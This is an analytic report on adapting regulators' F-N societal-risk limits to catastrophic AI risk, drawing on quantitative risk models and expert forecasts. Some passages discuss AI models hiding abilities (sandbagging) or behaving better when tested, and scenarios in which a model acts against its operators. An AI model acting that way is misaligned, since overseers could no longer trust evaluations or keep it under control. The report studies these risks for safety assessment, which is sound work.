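Limits on individual risk can be applied to human extinction without extrapolation, because each person's yearly chance of dying in an event that kills everyone equals the yearly chance of the event. HSE's upper boundary for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the Dutch legal limit is 1 in a million. An extinction risk above either figure would exceed what that country allows for a single person living beside a chemical works, even without counting the other deaths. These are only outer limits, since they ignore both the number of deaths and the loss of future generations.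 The British individual limit is 80 million times higher than the British societal risk line extended to extinction, and no British regulator has said where between the two a limit for extinction should lie.

### Where dam and reactor regulators stop

Dam engineers regularly deal with possible death tolls in the thousands, and their guidelines treat the largest tolls differently. The US Army Corps of Engineers has a limit line for existing dams that falls to once in a million years at 1,000 deaths. For larger tolls at lower frequencies, the Corps relies on an official review of the dam's benefits and risks instead of the line.

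The Australian National Committee on Large Dams chose a different solution in its 2003 guidelines. Its limit for existing dams fell to once in 100,000 years at 100 deaths and stayed there for higher death tolls, because the committee doubted that engineers could realistically assure a lower risk with existing knowledge. This avoids asking for proof that nobody can supply, but it sets the same limit for a dam that could kill 10,000 people as for one that could kill 100. The American approach can treat the larger dam more strictly, but it leaves that decision to whoever conducts the review.

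American reactor regulation still uses a descendant of Farmer's graph. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, developed a method for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, and NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) endorsed it. Designers group similar accident sequences into families and plot each family as a point against a line called the frequency-consequence target. The vertical axis shows frequency per plant per year, and the horizontal axis shows the radiation dose over 30 days at the edge of the site, rather than deaths. One of the line's anchor points is a life-threatening dose of 750 rem at a frequency of once in two million years.

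Because the target judges each family separately, it has the usual weakness of plotting single points. The method therefore also checks three totals for the whole plant:

- Accidents that give a dose above 0.1 rem at the site boundary may happen no more than once a year.
- The average person within a mile may have a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 2 million of dying soon after an accident.
- The average person within ten miles may have a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 500,000 of dying later from cancer caused by an accident.

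The last two limit individual risk. They give the same result for a village and a city, so even the totals don't restrict how many people one accident may kill.

The NRC stresses that the target is not a regulatory limit. Designers use it to find out which accidents and equipment deserve most attention, which is close to the screening role that Spouge and Skjong recommend. They count a family of accidents as significant if its dose is above 2.5 millirem and it comes within 1% of the target, using high estimates of both frequency and dose. The graph ends at a frequency of once in two million years, but the NRC tells applicants not to treat this as a hard cut-off. They must also consider uncertainty and "cliff-edge effects", in which a small change in the plant makes an accident much worse.

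The method has survived the regulatory changes of 2026. NRC (2026) guidance from June on changes to licensed plants still refers to plants licensed with it. In March the NRC approved Part 53, an optional new set of rules for licensing reactors. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants under Part 53 propose their own "comprehensive risk metrics" and targets. The metrics should approximate the total risk from the facility, according to the rule's preamble, quoted in the American Nuclear Society presentation *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026). Part 53 still includes some fixed limits. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists a limit of 25 rem over two hours at the site boundary for accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand.

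Part 53 calls for a total, which single points can't provide, but doesn't specify how large that total may be. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for leaving "safe enough" undefined, and predicts that most applicants will fall back on the established health goals to avoid trouble, which would make those goals an unwritten standard. In August the NRC published a draft guide on acceptable metrics and targets, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and took comments until 21 September.

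### How far apart the limits are

Spouge and Skjong collected societal risk criteria from several industries and countries. The following limits are calculated from the upper lines of those criteria at 1,000 deaths, with the British chemical line added for comparison.

| Activity | Upper line | Limit for 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical sites, Netherlands | 0.001/N² | once in a billion years |
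| Chemical sites, Flanders | 0.01/N² | once in 100 million years |
| Road tunnels, Denmark | 0.4/N² | once in 2.5 million years |
| Chemical sites, Hong Kong | 0.001/N | once in a million years |
| Chemical sites, Britain (HSE's line) | 0.01/N | once in 100,000 years |
| Road tunnels, Italy | 0.1/N | once in 10,000 years |
| Transport of dangerous goods, Britain | 0.1/N | once in 10,000 years |

The limits differ by a factor of 100,000. Some of this difference arises because they apply to different things, such as tunnels, chemical sites and the transport of dangerous goods. But the limits for chemical sites alone differ by a factor of 10,000, and a plant in Flanders is allowed ten times the risk of one across the Dutch border. France has no limit line for such plants. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency describes its approach as a hybrid that can sort accidents into frequency classes.

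The gap between the strictest and most lenient lines in the table depends heavily on the death toll, because the lines have different slopes. The gap is a factor of 1,000 at ten deaths and would be a factor of 100 million at a million deaths if the lines continued that far. Risktec found a spread of more than a factor of 100 in its own comparison, and thought the Dutch line was restrictive enough to raise doubts about its merits.

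Flanders and Hong Kong apply their lines only up to 1,000 deaths. A line that stops could mean that larger accidents are forbidden or that nobody has decided whether to allow them, and an operator needs to know which.

### Three ways to choose a limit

Regulators have three main ways of deciding how high a line should be. One is to start from risks that people already accept. HSE did this when it turned the ministers' judgement about Canvey Island into a national criterion, and so did the NRC when it set its health goals at a thousandth of the risks Americans already faced from accidents and cancer. This approach at least ties the limit to real risks, but people may put up with a risk because they have no choice or don't know about it. There is also no accepted example to start from for accidents that kill a million people. Societies have lived through pandemics and wars on that scale, but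 no government has asked the public to approve such an event at a stated frequency.

Another way to set a limit is to copy one from a different industry. Spouge and Skjong consider this inappropriate for societal risk because industries differ in how much they benefit society. Their example is Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, which was far above the limit when the Dutch authorities applied their line for industrial sites to it. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line was wrong for airports, not that the airport was unacceptable. The expert group DEGAS attributed the failure of Dutch airport limits to an unreliable risk model instead. An AI developer that borrowed a line from the chemical industry would face both problems.

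The third way is cost-benefit analysis, which can either set the height of the line or replace it. A British advisory committee set the line this way for ports in 1991, raising or lowering it according to how many tonnes of dangerous goods a port handled, as a rough measure of the port's economic value. When the committee applied the method to the national trade, every British port fell below the level that called for scrutiny, although four needed a more detailed analysis to establish this. Spouge and Skjong infer that economic incentives and the ALARP principle had been enough without a line. The result could equally mean that the committee had set the line too high to identify any port for scrutiny.

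An alternative to using a limit line is to judge whether each safety measure is worth its cost. The shipping industry valued preventing one death at $3 million, and Spouge and Skjong's update raised this to about $7 million. Developer B's expected toll is one death a year, so removing the risk entirely would be worth about $7 million a year. If the true frequency were a thousand times higher, it would be worth about $7 billion a year. Cost-benefit analysis avoids choosing a limit, but it requires the same frequency that nobody can check, and its result is proportional to that frequency.

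Koessler and colleagues think that whoever sets an AI threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make these decisions. The ports example shows why a company shouldn't make them alone. If the limit rose with economic value, the developer with the highest revenue would get the most lenient one, although in the worst case its models would threaten the same 8 billion people as any other developer's.

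## Building a curve for an AI model from a risk model

To compare its AI model with a limit line, a developer would have to build the model's curve from a risk model, much as dam engineers multiply the probabilities of each step from the first event to the breach. The developer would list the ways its AI model could cause deaths, estimate how often each one begins and how often it runs to the end, and then estimate how many people would die. None of the closest published methods produces a curve.

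### Listing the scenarios

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six kinds of AI catastrophe, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. For each one, Chin traces a path from a hazard to an event and its consequences, but gives no numbers. For a biological or chemical attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass casualties. Most organisations do not even systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

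Gradual loss of control fits badly on an F-N graph, which counts separate events. If people hand more and more decisions to AI systems over ten years and deaths follow, there is no single accident to count. A developer would have to report this scenario some other way.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer's list has three scenarios. The numbers are invented and describe one model over one year.

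| Scenario | Attempts or triggers per year | Chance that each step succeeds | Deadly events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1,000 | 1/100, 1/100 | 0.1 |
| Misuse | 20 | 1/10, 1/10, 1/20 | 0.01 |
| Loss of control | 0.1 | 1/10, 1/10, 1/10 | 0.0001 |

In the accident scenario, the model makes a dangerous mistake 1,000 times a year. An automatic check misses one mistake in 100, and the people in charge miss one in 100 of those. In the misuse scenario, 20 attackers try each year, and each must get past the model's safeguards, complete their preparations and carry out the attack. In the loss-of-control scenario, the model starts to act against its operators' wishes about once in ten years, and this causes deaths only if three layers of protection fail. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred.

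Test results can inform some of these numbers. Testers who try to get past the safeguards provide evidence about the first step of misuse. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, provides evidence about the second. No test measures how many people a successful attack would kill, so the developer has to estimate that from past disasters and expert judgement.

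For this last part, the developer needs a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. The example uses power laws, so the chance that a deadly event kills at least N people is 1/N^a. The exponent a is 1.5 for accidents, 1 for misuse and 0.5 for loss of control. Multiplying these chances by the frequencies in the first table gives a curve for each scenario, and adding the three curves gives the model's curve.

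| Deaths (N) | Accident | Misuse | Loss of control | Whole model (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 2.1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in 10 million |

Loss of control accounts for only about 0.1% of deadly events, but for 91% of those that kill a million people or more. With a cut-off of 8 billion deaths, it also accounts for 97% of the model's expected fatalities, which are about 18 a year. The overall curve flattens towards the right, from a slope of about −1.4 between 1 and 100 deaths to about −0.6 between 10,000 and a million, because the scenario with the heaviest tail accounts for a growing share of events as the death toll rises.

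The frequencies set the height of each scenario's curve, and the distribution of death tolls sets its slope. Twice as many attackers would double the misuse curve at every death toll. Lowering the misuse exponent from 1 to 0.7 would leave the frequency of deadly attacks unchanged but make attacks with a million or more deaths 63 times as frequent. If the developer used only the average toll of a deadly attack, about 23 deaths with the same cut-off, the misuse curve would stop there.

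### Simulating two kinds of uncertainty

Three simple scenarios need only multiplication and addition. For a larger model, the developer would simulate many years on a computer. For each year, the computer draws a random number of attempts, decides at random whether each step succeeds, and draws a death toll for each successful attempt. The developer can then plot the curve from the simulated events as if they were accident records. In the example, an event with a million deaths would occur about once in nine million simulated years.

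This procedure treats the inputs as known, but the developer may not know whether 20 attackers or 200 will try. An outer loop can account for that uncertainty by repeating the simulation with different inputs. Each time, the computer samples one complete set of inputs from the plausible ranges and simulates enough years to plot a curve. The spread between the resulting curves shows how unsure the developer is.

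*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) places these results on a scale that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. At level 0, analysts only identify the hazard. The next levels cover worst cases and best estimates, level 4 produces a single risk curve, and level 5 produces a family of curves. The paper recommends aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high.

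### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt so far is a general method and nine worked models that SaferAI, a research organisation, published in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. Combining the possible kinds of attacker, target and attack gave 560 scenarios, so the researchers selected a small set that seemed realistic and representative.

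In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and estimated the risk without AI from historical data. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model. To test whether such reviews would catch errors, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reviewer objected to all three.

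To add the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a given task but nothing harder, and to estimate each number in the risk model for attackers with access to it. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model playing five different cybersecurity experts.

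The best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected yearly loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Systems that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised it further. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The estimated loss fell in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which had allowed for some very large values. This lowered the average, so part of the apparent reduction in risk came from a thinner tail.

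### Why the cyber results are not an F-N curve

The cyber models produce a full probability distribution, but it describes the expected yearly loss in dollars. The simulation has only the outer loop, which varies the inputs to reflect the experts' uncertainty and calculates an average loss for each set of inputs. It doesn't simulate how losses vary from year to year. So if the models give a 5% chance that the average yearly loss is above $1 billion, the chance of losing more than $1 billion next year may be different.

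The difference can be large, as it is for Developer B, whose model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. If the experts were certain of B's numbers, every run of this kind of simulation would give exactly one expected death a year. The distribution would be a single spike at one death, and it would not show that a million people could die.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that experts find it hard to account for this when estimating an average, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of harm above a given amount. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

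To produce an F-N curve, SaferAI would need to replace the damage per attack with a distribution of deaths and add the inner loop. Converting dollars into deaths at the official value of a life would not work, because a company can pay a large ransom without anyone dying, while an attack on a hospital could kill patients but do little financial damage. The analyst would also need to estimate, for example, how long the hospital's systems stay down and how many patients depend on them. Some work on biological risk gets closer to an F-N curve. According to Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti has estimated how much the probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise if AI helped more science students make dangerous pathogens.

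### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, cover more kinds of harm but in less detail. They consider precise probabilities unrealistic for events without precedent, so their assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity, each of which can span a factor of ten. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

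Assessors start by listing the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could harm. They then trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to their causes. According to Touzet and colleagues, the severity scale has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

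Each assessed scenario therefore covers an area of the graph instead of a single point. To turn these areas into a rough F-N curve, someone would have to assign a range of deaths to each severity level, state the period each likelihood covers, and add up the frequencies from the most severe level down. If 20 scenarios each had a yearly likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, their combined frequency would be between once in 5,000 years and once in 500. A curve that wide could rarely show whether a model was above or below a nearby limit.

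### What makes AI harder than a chemical plant

An analyst can count the people who live near a chemical plant, and can estimate from weather and population maps how many people a toxic cloud would reach. An AI model, by contrast, may run in thousands of organisations and affect people who have never used it, so the number exposed can be anything from one person to everyone alive. That number depends on who uses the model, what they connect it to and how other people respond.

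Attackers, unlike leaking gas, can also learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker can apply the lessons of 100 failed attempts to the 101st, so a calculation that treats the attempts as independent will understate the risk. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough to double his chance after every 20 attempts, that rises to 46%. Defenders learn too, which could lower the risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an overview that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, most current risk models describe one attack against one fixed set of defences.

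The AI model may also change before the analysis is finished. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. They link their estimates to benchmark scores, so that updating the estimates for a new AI model should need only a new score. This stops working once a model solves every task, because the benchmark then can't distinguish it from a stronger one.

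Finally, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in normal use or deliberately hide an ability (known as sandbagging). A pressure gauge at a chemical works may be inaccurate, but it does not change its readings because it is being inspected.

### Failures that happen together

If a model hides its abilities, every estimate based on its tests will be too low at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this has happened in the invented misuse scenario, and that each of the three steps is then five times as likely to succeed. Attacks would be 125 times as frequent in that case, which raises the average frequency from 0.01 to 0.134 a year. Giving each step an independent 10% chance of the same error would raise the average to only 0.027. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of hidden abilities would outweigh every other number in their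 risk models if they included it.

The same problem arises when many copies of one model share a flaw. Suppose a model runs in 100 control systems, and once a year they all receive the same unusual data on the same day. Each copy has a 1% chance of mishandling the data, and each failure kills ten people. The table counts all the deaths on that day as one event and shows the yearly chance of reaching each death toll.

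| How the copies fail | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 deaths | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 10^200 | 10 |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| All of the risk is shared | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

In the middle row, all the copies have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing together, and otherwise each has a 0.9% chance of failing alone. The average is the same in all three rows, and the chance of ten or more deaths barely changes between the first two. But sharing only a tenth of the risk makes an event with 100 or more deaths about 13,000 times as likely. Records of small accidents would hardly help the developer tell the first two rows apart.

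Copies of an AI model are identical, so a single update or a newly discovered way around the safeguards can affect all of them at once. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of healthcare providers that adopt similar models and so repeat the same mistakes in diagnosis. By contrast, when chemical plants share a faulty type of valve, the valves seldom all fail on the same day.

Analysts can represent such links by adding a shared cause to the model or by using a copula, a formula that describes how strongly several risks move together but not why. Finding numbers for the links is difficult. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have ten possible pairwise links and ten inputs have 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent. The SaferAI models partly avoid this assumption, because the experts estimated each step assuming that the previous one had succeeded. But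 these models ignore the likelihood that more attackers will try if attacks succeed more often.

A developer can add the curves of separate scenarios without knowing how the scenarios depend on one another, because average frequencies add regardless. Dependence matters within a scenario, where the analyst multiplies probabilities, and when several failures combine into one larger event.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

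Adding a missing scenario can only raise a curve. If the developer in the invented example had overlooked loss of control, its estimate of the frequency of deadly events would be only 0.1% too low. But its estimate for events with a million or more deaths would be too low by a factor of 11, and it would estimate about 0.5 expected fatalities a year instead of 18.

Risk analysts sometimes add a "leak" term to allow for routes to harm that they haven't modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, and argue that new kinds are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is plausible for the average cost of cybercrime, most of which comes from familiar attacks, but weaker for the tail, because an unprecedented catastrophe may well begin in a new way.

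Jackson and colleagues report the view that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that an AI model exceeds a limit but not that it complies with one. Adding a leak term, which covers scenarios missing from the risk model, would help only if the developer also chose a distribution of deaths for it, and nobody has evidence about how deadly an unknown scenario would be.

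### The case for modelling anyway

The people who build these models know most of these objections and have published many of them. They reply that developers and governments will make decisions about AI risk anyway, and that an explicit estimate is easier to correct than a vague one. Nobody can disprove a company's claim that its model does not "significantly" increase a risk. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage doesn't rise, reviewers know that something in the model needs to change. They also think that mapping the steps is useful before anyone adds numbers, because it shows which step stops most attacks and where better tests are needed.

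The workshop participants did not agree on how to validate a model of events that have never happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the model. They recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. A decision-maker may only need to know which of three safety measures would help most, and two models may give the same answer to that question even if their estimates of the total damage differ.

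These are good reasons to build risk models, but they apply better to the left side of the curve than to the tail. Cyberattacks are common enough that a tenfold error would show up within a year or two, but estimates of the tail are as hard to check as Developer B's. Rankings can also depend on the tail. In the invented example, loss of control causes by far the most expected deaths, and it would still rank first if its frequency were ten times lower. But if its exponent were 1 instead of 0.5, it would cause only about 0.002 expected deaths a year and rank last. The developer couldn't determine which exponent is right by testing the AI model.

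## Expert forecasts as points on an AI curve

People can estimate how heavy a developer's tail is, even though testing can't measure it. Several research groups have asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI is to cause at least a given number of deaths within a given period. Each answer is one point on an F-N graph.

### From a chance to a yearly frequency

The forecasts cover anything from one year to most of a century, so anyone comparing them must first convert them to yearly frequencies. If F stays constant, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − e^(−FT), so a forecast that puts this chance at p implies

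F = −ln(1 − p) / T

The formula matters most when the chance is large. A 62% chance over 24.5 years implies 0.039 events a year, while dividing p by T gives 0.025.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which forecasters may not believe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly rates from forecasts of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. For genetically engineered pathogens, the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, implied a yearly risk of 0.04% up to 2030 and 0.06% from 2030 to 2050, so a constant rate fits them fairly well. The experts' forecasts implied that the yearly risk would nearly double.

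### Epidemics that people cause

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, or about once in 330 years. Because the question covers a single year, converting the probability to an annual frequency doesn't require assuming a constant rate.

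This point covers all human-caused epidemics, whether or not AI contributes. The experts also gave forecasts that assumed particular AI abilities. Their median rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The difference, about one extra epidemic every 80 years, doesn't isolate the risk that AI adds, because the 0.3% forecast presumably already included some chance that AI would gain such abilities by 2028.

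Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant the point should immediately move up fivefold.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 77 people about a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Before learning the results, the forecasters gave a median chance of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with access to AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median to 0.2%. When they imagined a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely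 to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%.

These conditional answers are useful even if the baseline is wrong, because they show how far experts expect a safeguard to move the point. In the 2025 survey, the experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

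### A trial curve from the 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts of larger AI catastrophes come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

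One question asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and another asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. For the years up to 2100, the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. With a world population of 8 billion and a period of 78 years, these become two points:

| Deaths (N) | Chance by 2100 | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths |
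|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 2.13% | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.38% | 0.5 in 10,000 |

Between the two points, the death toll rises tenfold and the frequency falls by a factor of 5.7. Since log₁₀ 5.7 is about 0.75, a straight line through the points on log-log axes has a slope of about −0.75.

With a tail this heavy, expected fatalities depend mostly on the largest events. If the line is straight between the two points, catastrophes with 800 million or more deaths kill an average of about 910,000 people a year, and extinction accounts for 390,000 of them. Extending the line down to one death would raise the average to about 1.6 million.

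A straight line always fits two points, so they can't show whether a straight line is the right shape. The slope is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. An extinction forecast of 0.2% instead of 0.38% would have made the slope about −1.

The superforecasters' medians for 2030 give a lower, steeper curve. They were 0.01% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 0.0001% for extinction, a hundredfold drop that gives a slope of −2. The implied frequency of the smaller catastrophe was about 1 in 80,000 per year up to 2030 and 25 times higher afterwards. A developer reporting its risk for the coming year would have needed the 2030 curve, since the average over the century describes neither period well.

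These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the questions with known answers, reports that the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The participants who were most accurate on the short-run questions were no more and no less worried about extinction than the others, so giving their views more weight would do little to change the long-run forecasts.

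### The 2026 round

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute put the question about a tenth of humanity to a new panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. This time the participants answered separately for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while under rapid progress it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a chance of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 under slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress. The table converts these chances to yearly frequencies within each period, counting to the end of each year named.

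| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 22 in 10,000 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 4.6 in 10,000 | 21 in 10,000 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 2.0 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |

Under rapid progress, a constant rate fits the forecasts well until 2050, after which the frequency halves. The experts may expect the world to become safer. A forecaster who expects no change could also produce this pattern, because if nothing has gone wrong by 2050, AI was probably less dangerous than people feared.

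The slow scenario averages 2.7 in 10,000 per year over the whole period, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure from 2022. The rapid scenario is about five times higher. Combining the two into one point would require the probability of each scenario and a forecast for the scenarios between them.

The panel also forecast much smaller events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public 35%. At a constant rate, the experts' forecast implies about one such event every 25 years, and the superforecasters' forecast about one every 20 years. A constant rate is reasonable here because it implies that if an event happens by 2050, there is a 51% chance that it happens by 2035, close to the experts' forecast of 50%.

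This forecast shows that the trial curve can't continue to the left as a straight line. Extended to 50 deaths, the line from 2022 implies about 73 AI disasters of that size every year, roughly 1,500 times as many as the superforecasters expected in 2026. If the curve instead runs straight from their 50-death point to the 2022 point at 800 million, its slope there is only −0.31, and expected fatalities fall from 1.6 million a year to about 1.0 million. This drop is modest for such a large change to the left side of the curve, because the two points on the right account for most of the expected fatalities.

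### A survey that spread points over five levels

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 on 24 AI risks, from weapons and cyberattacks to false information. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to say "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years, first if nobody took extra precautions against AI risks and then if companies and governments made pragmatic efforts. The experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity and rated only the risks they knew about.

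Three of the levels involve deaths. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" harm means 100 to a million, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million. Adding the points, starting with "catastrophic" harm, should therefore give the chances of more than a million deaths, at least 100, and at least one, from the same forecasters and for the same five years. This is close to what an F-N curve needs.

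The levels cover nine other kinds of harm. A $100 billion financial loss counts as catastrophic, and so does a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so someone who put 20 points on the top level may not have been thinking of deaths.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without extra precautions was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. These are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the institute's forecasts are medians. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached 10%, and five remained above 10% with pragmatic efforts.

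A 21% chance over five years converts to about once in 21 years, but that isn't the frequency of events with a million deaths. MIT Sloan's summary of the study is therefore premature in describing the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds", because the thresholds that Saeri and colleagues cite come from guidelines for American dams, whose limit lines are about deaths. The conclusion could still be right. Even if only a thousandth of the 21% referred to deaths, an event with more than a million deaths would happen about once in 21,000 years, which is about 4,700 times the frequency on the extended British line. But we can't tell from the survey whether the true share is one in a thousand or one in two.

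The 24 risks overlap, so adding them up would not help. For example, an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, since catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated.

To compare the risks, the researchers reduced each distribution to an average severity between 1 and 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points on the five levels, which scores 2.55. A risk with 45 points on "minor" and 55 on "substantial" gets the same score, although its chance of a catastrophe is zero rather than 5%. Like expected fatalities, an average severity doesn't show the tail of the distribution. It also treats every step between levels as equally large.

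### Why the points don't join up

The table compares the forecasts that mention deaths with the British line, F = 0.01/N. The frequencies for 2100 are averages over the whole period.

| Forecast | Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency | Times the British line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disaster by 2050, experts in 2026 (also counts $100 billion in damage) | 50 | 1 in 25 | 200 |
| Human-caused epidemic in 2028, experts in 2025 | 100,000 | 1 in 330 | 30,000 |
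| AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress, experts in 2026 | 800 million | 1 in 3,700 | 22 million |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress, experts in 2026 | 800 million | 1 in 710 | 110 million |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters in 2022 | 800 million | 1 in 3,600 | 22 million |
| AI extinction by 2100, superforecasters in 2022 | 8 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 39 million |

The frequencies describe different things, so they don't form a single curve. The epidemic forecast covers only epidemics, including those in which AI plays no part, while the other forecasts cover any disaster AI might cause. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a billion people would count towards both the epidemic point and the catastrophe points, but an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count only towards the catastrophe points.

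Combining forecasts that cover different periods can even produce an impossible curve. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* collects forecasts from online prediction platforms, including a 44% chance of a disaster with $1 trillion in damage before 2070. The forecast for a disaster with $100 billion in damage or a million deaths had an earlier deadline and a lower probability. Joining the two points would give a curve that rises with the size of the disaster, which is impossible because every disaster with $1 trillion in damage also causes at least $100 billion in damage.

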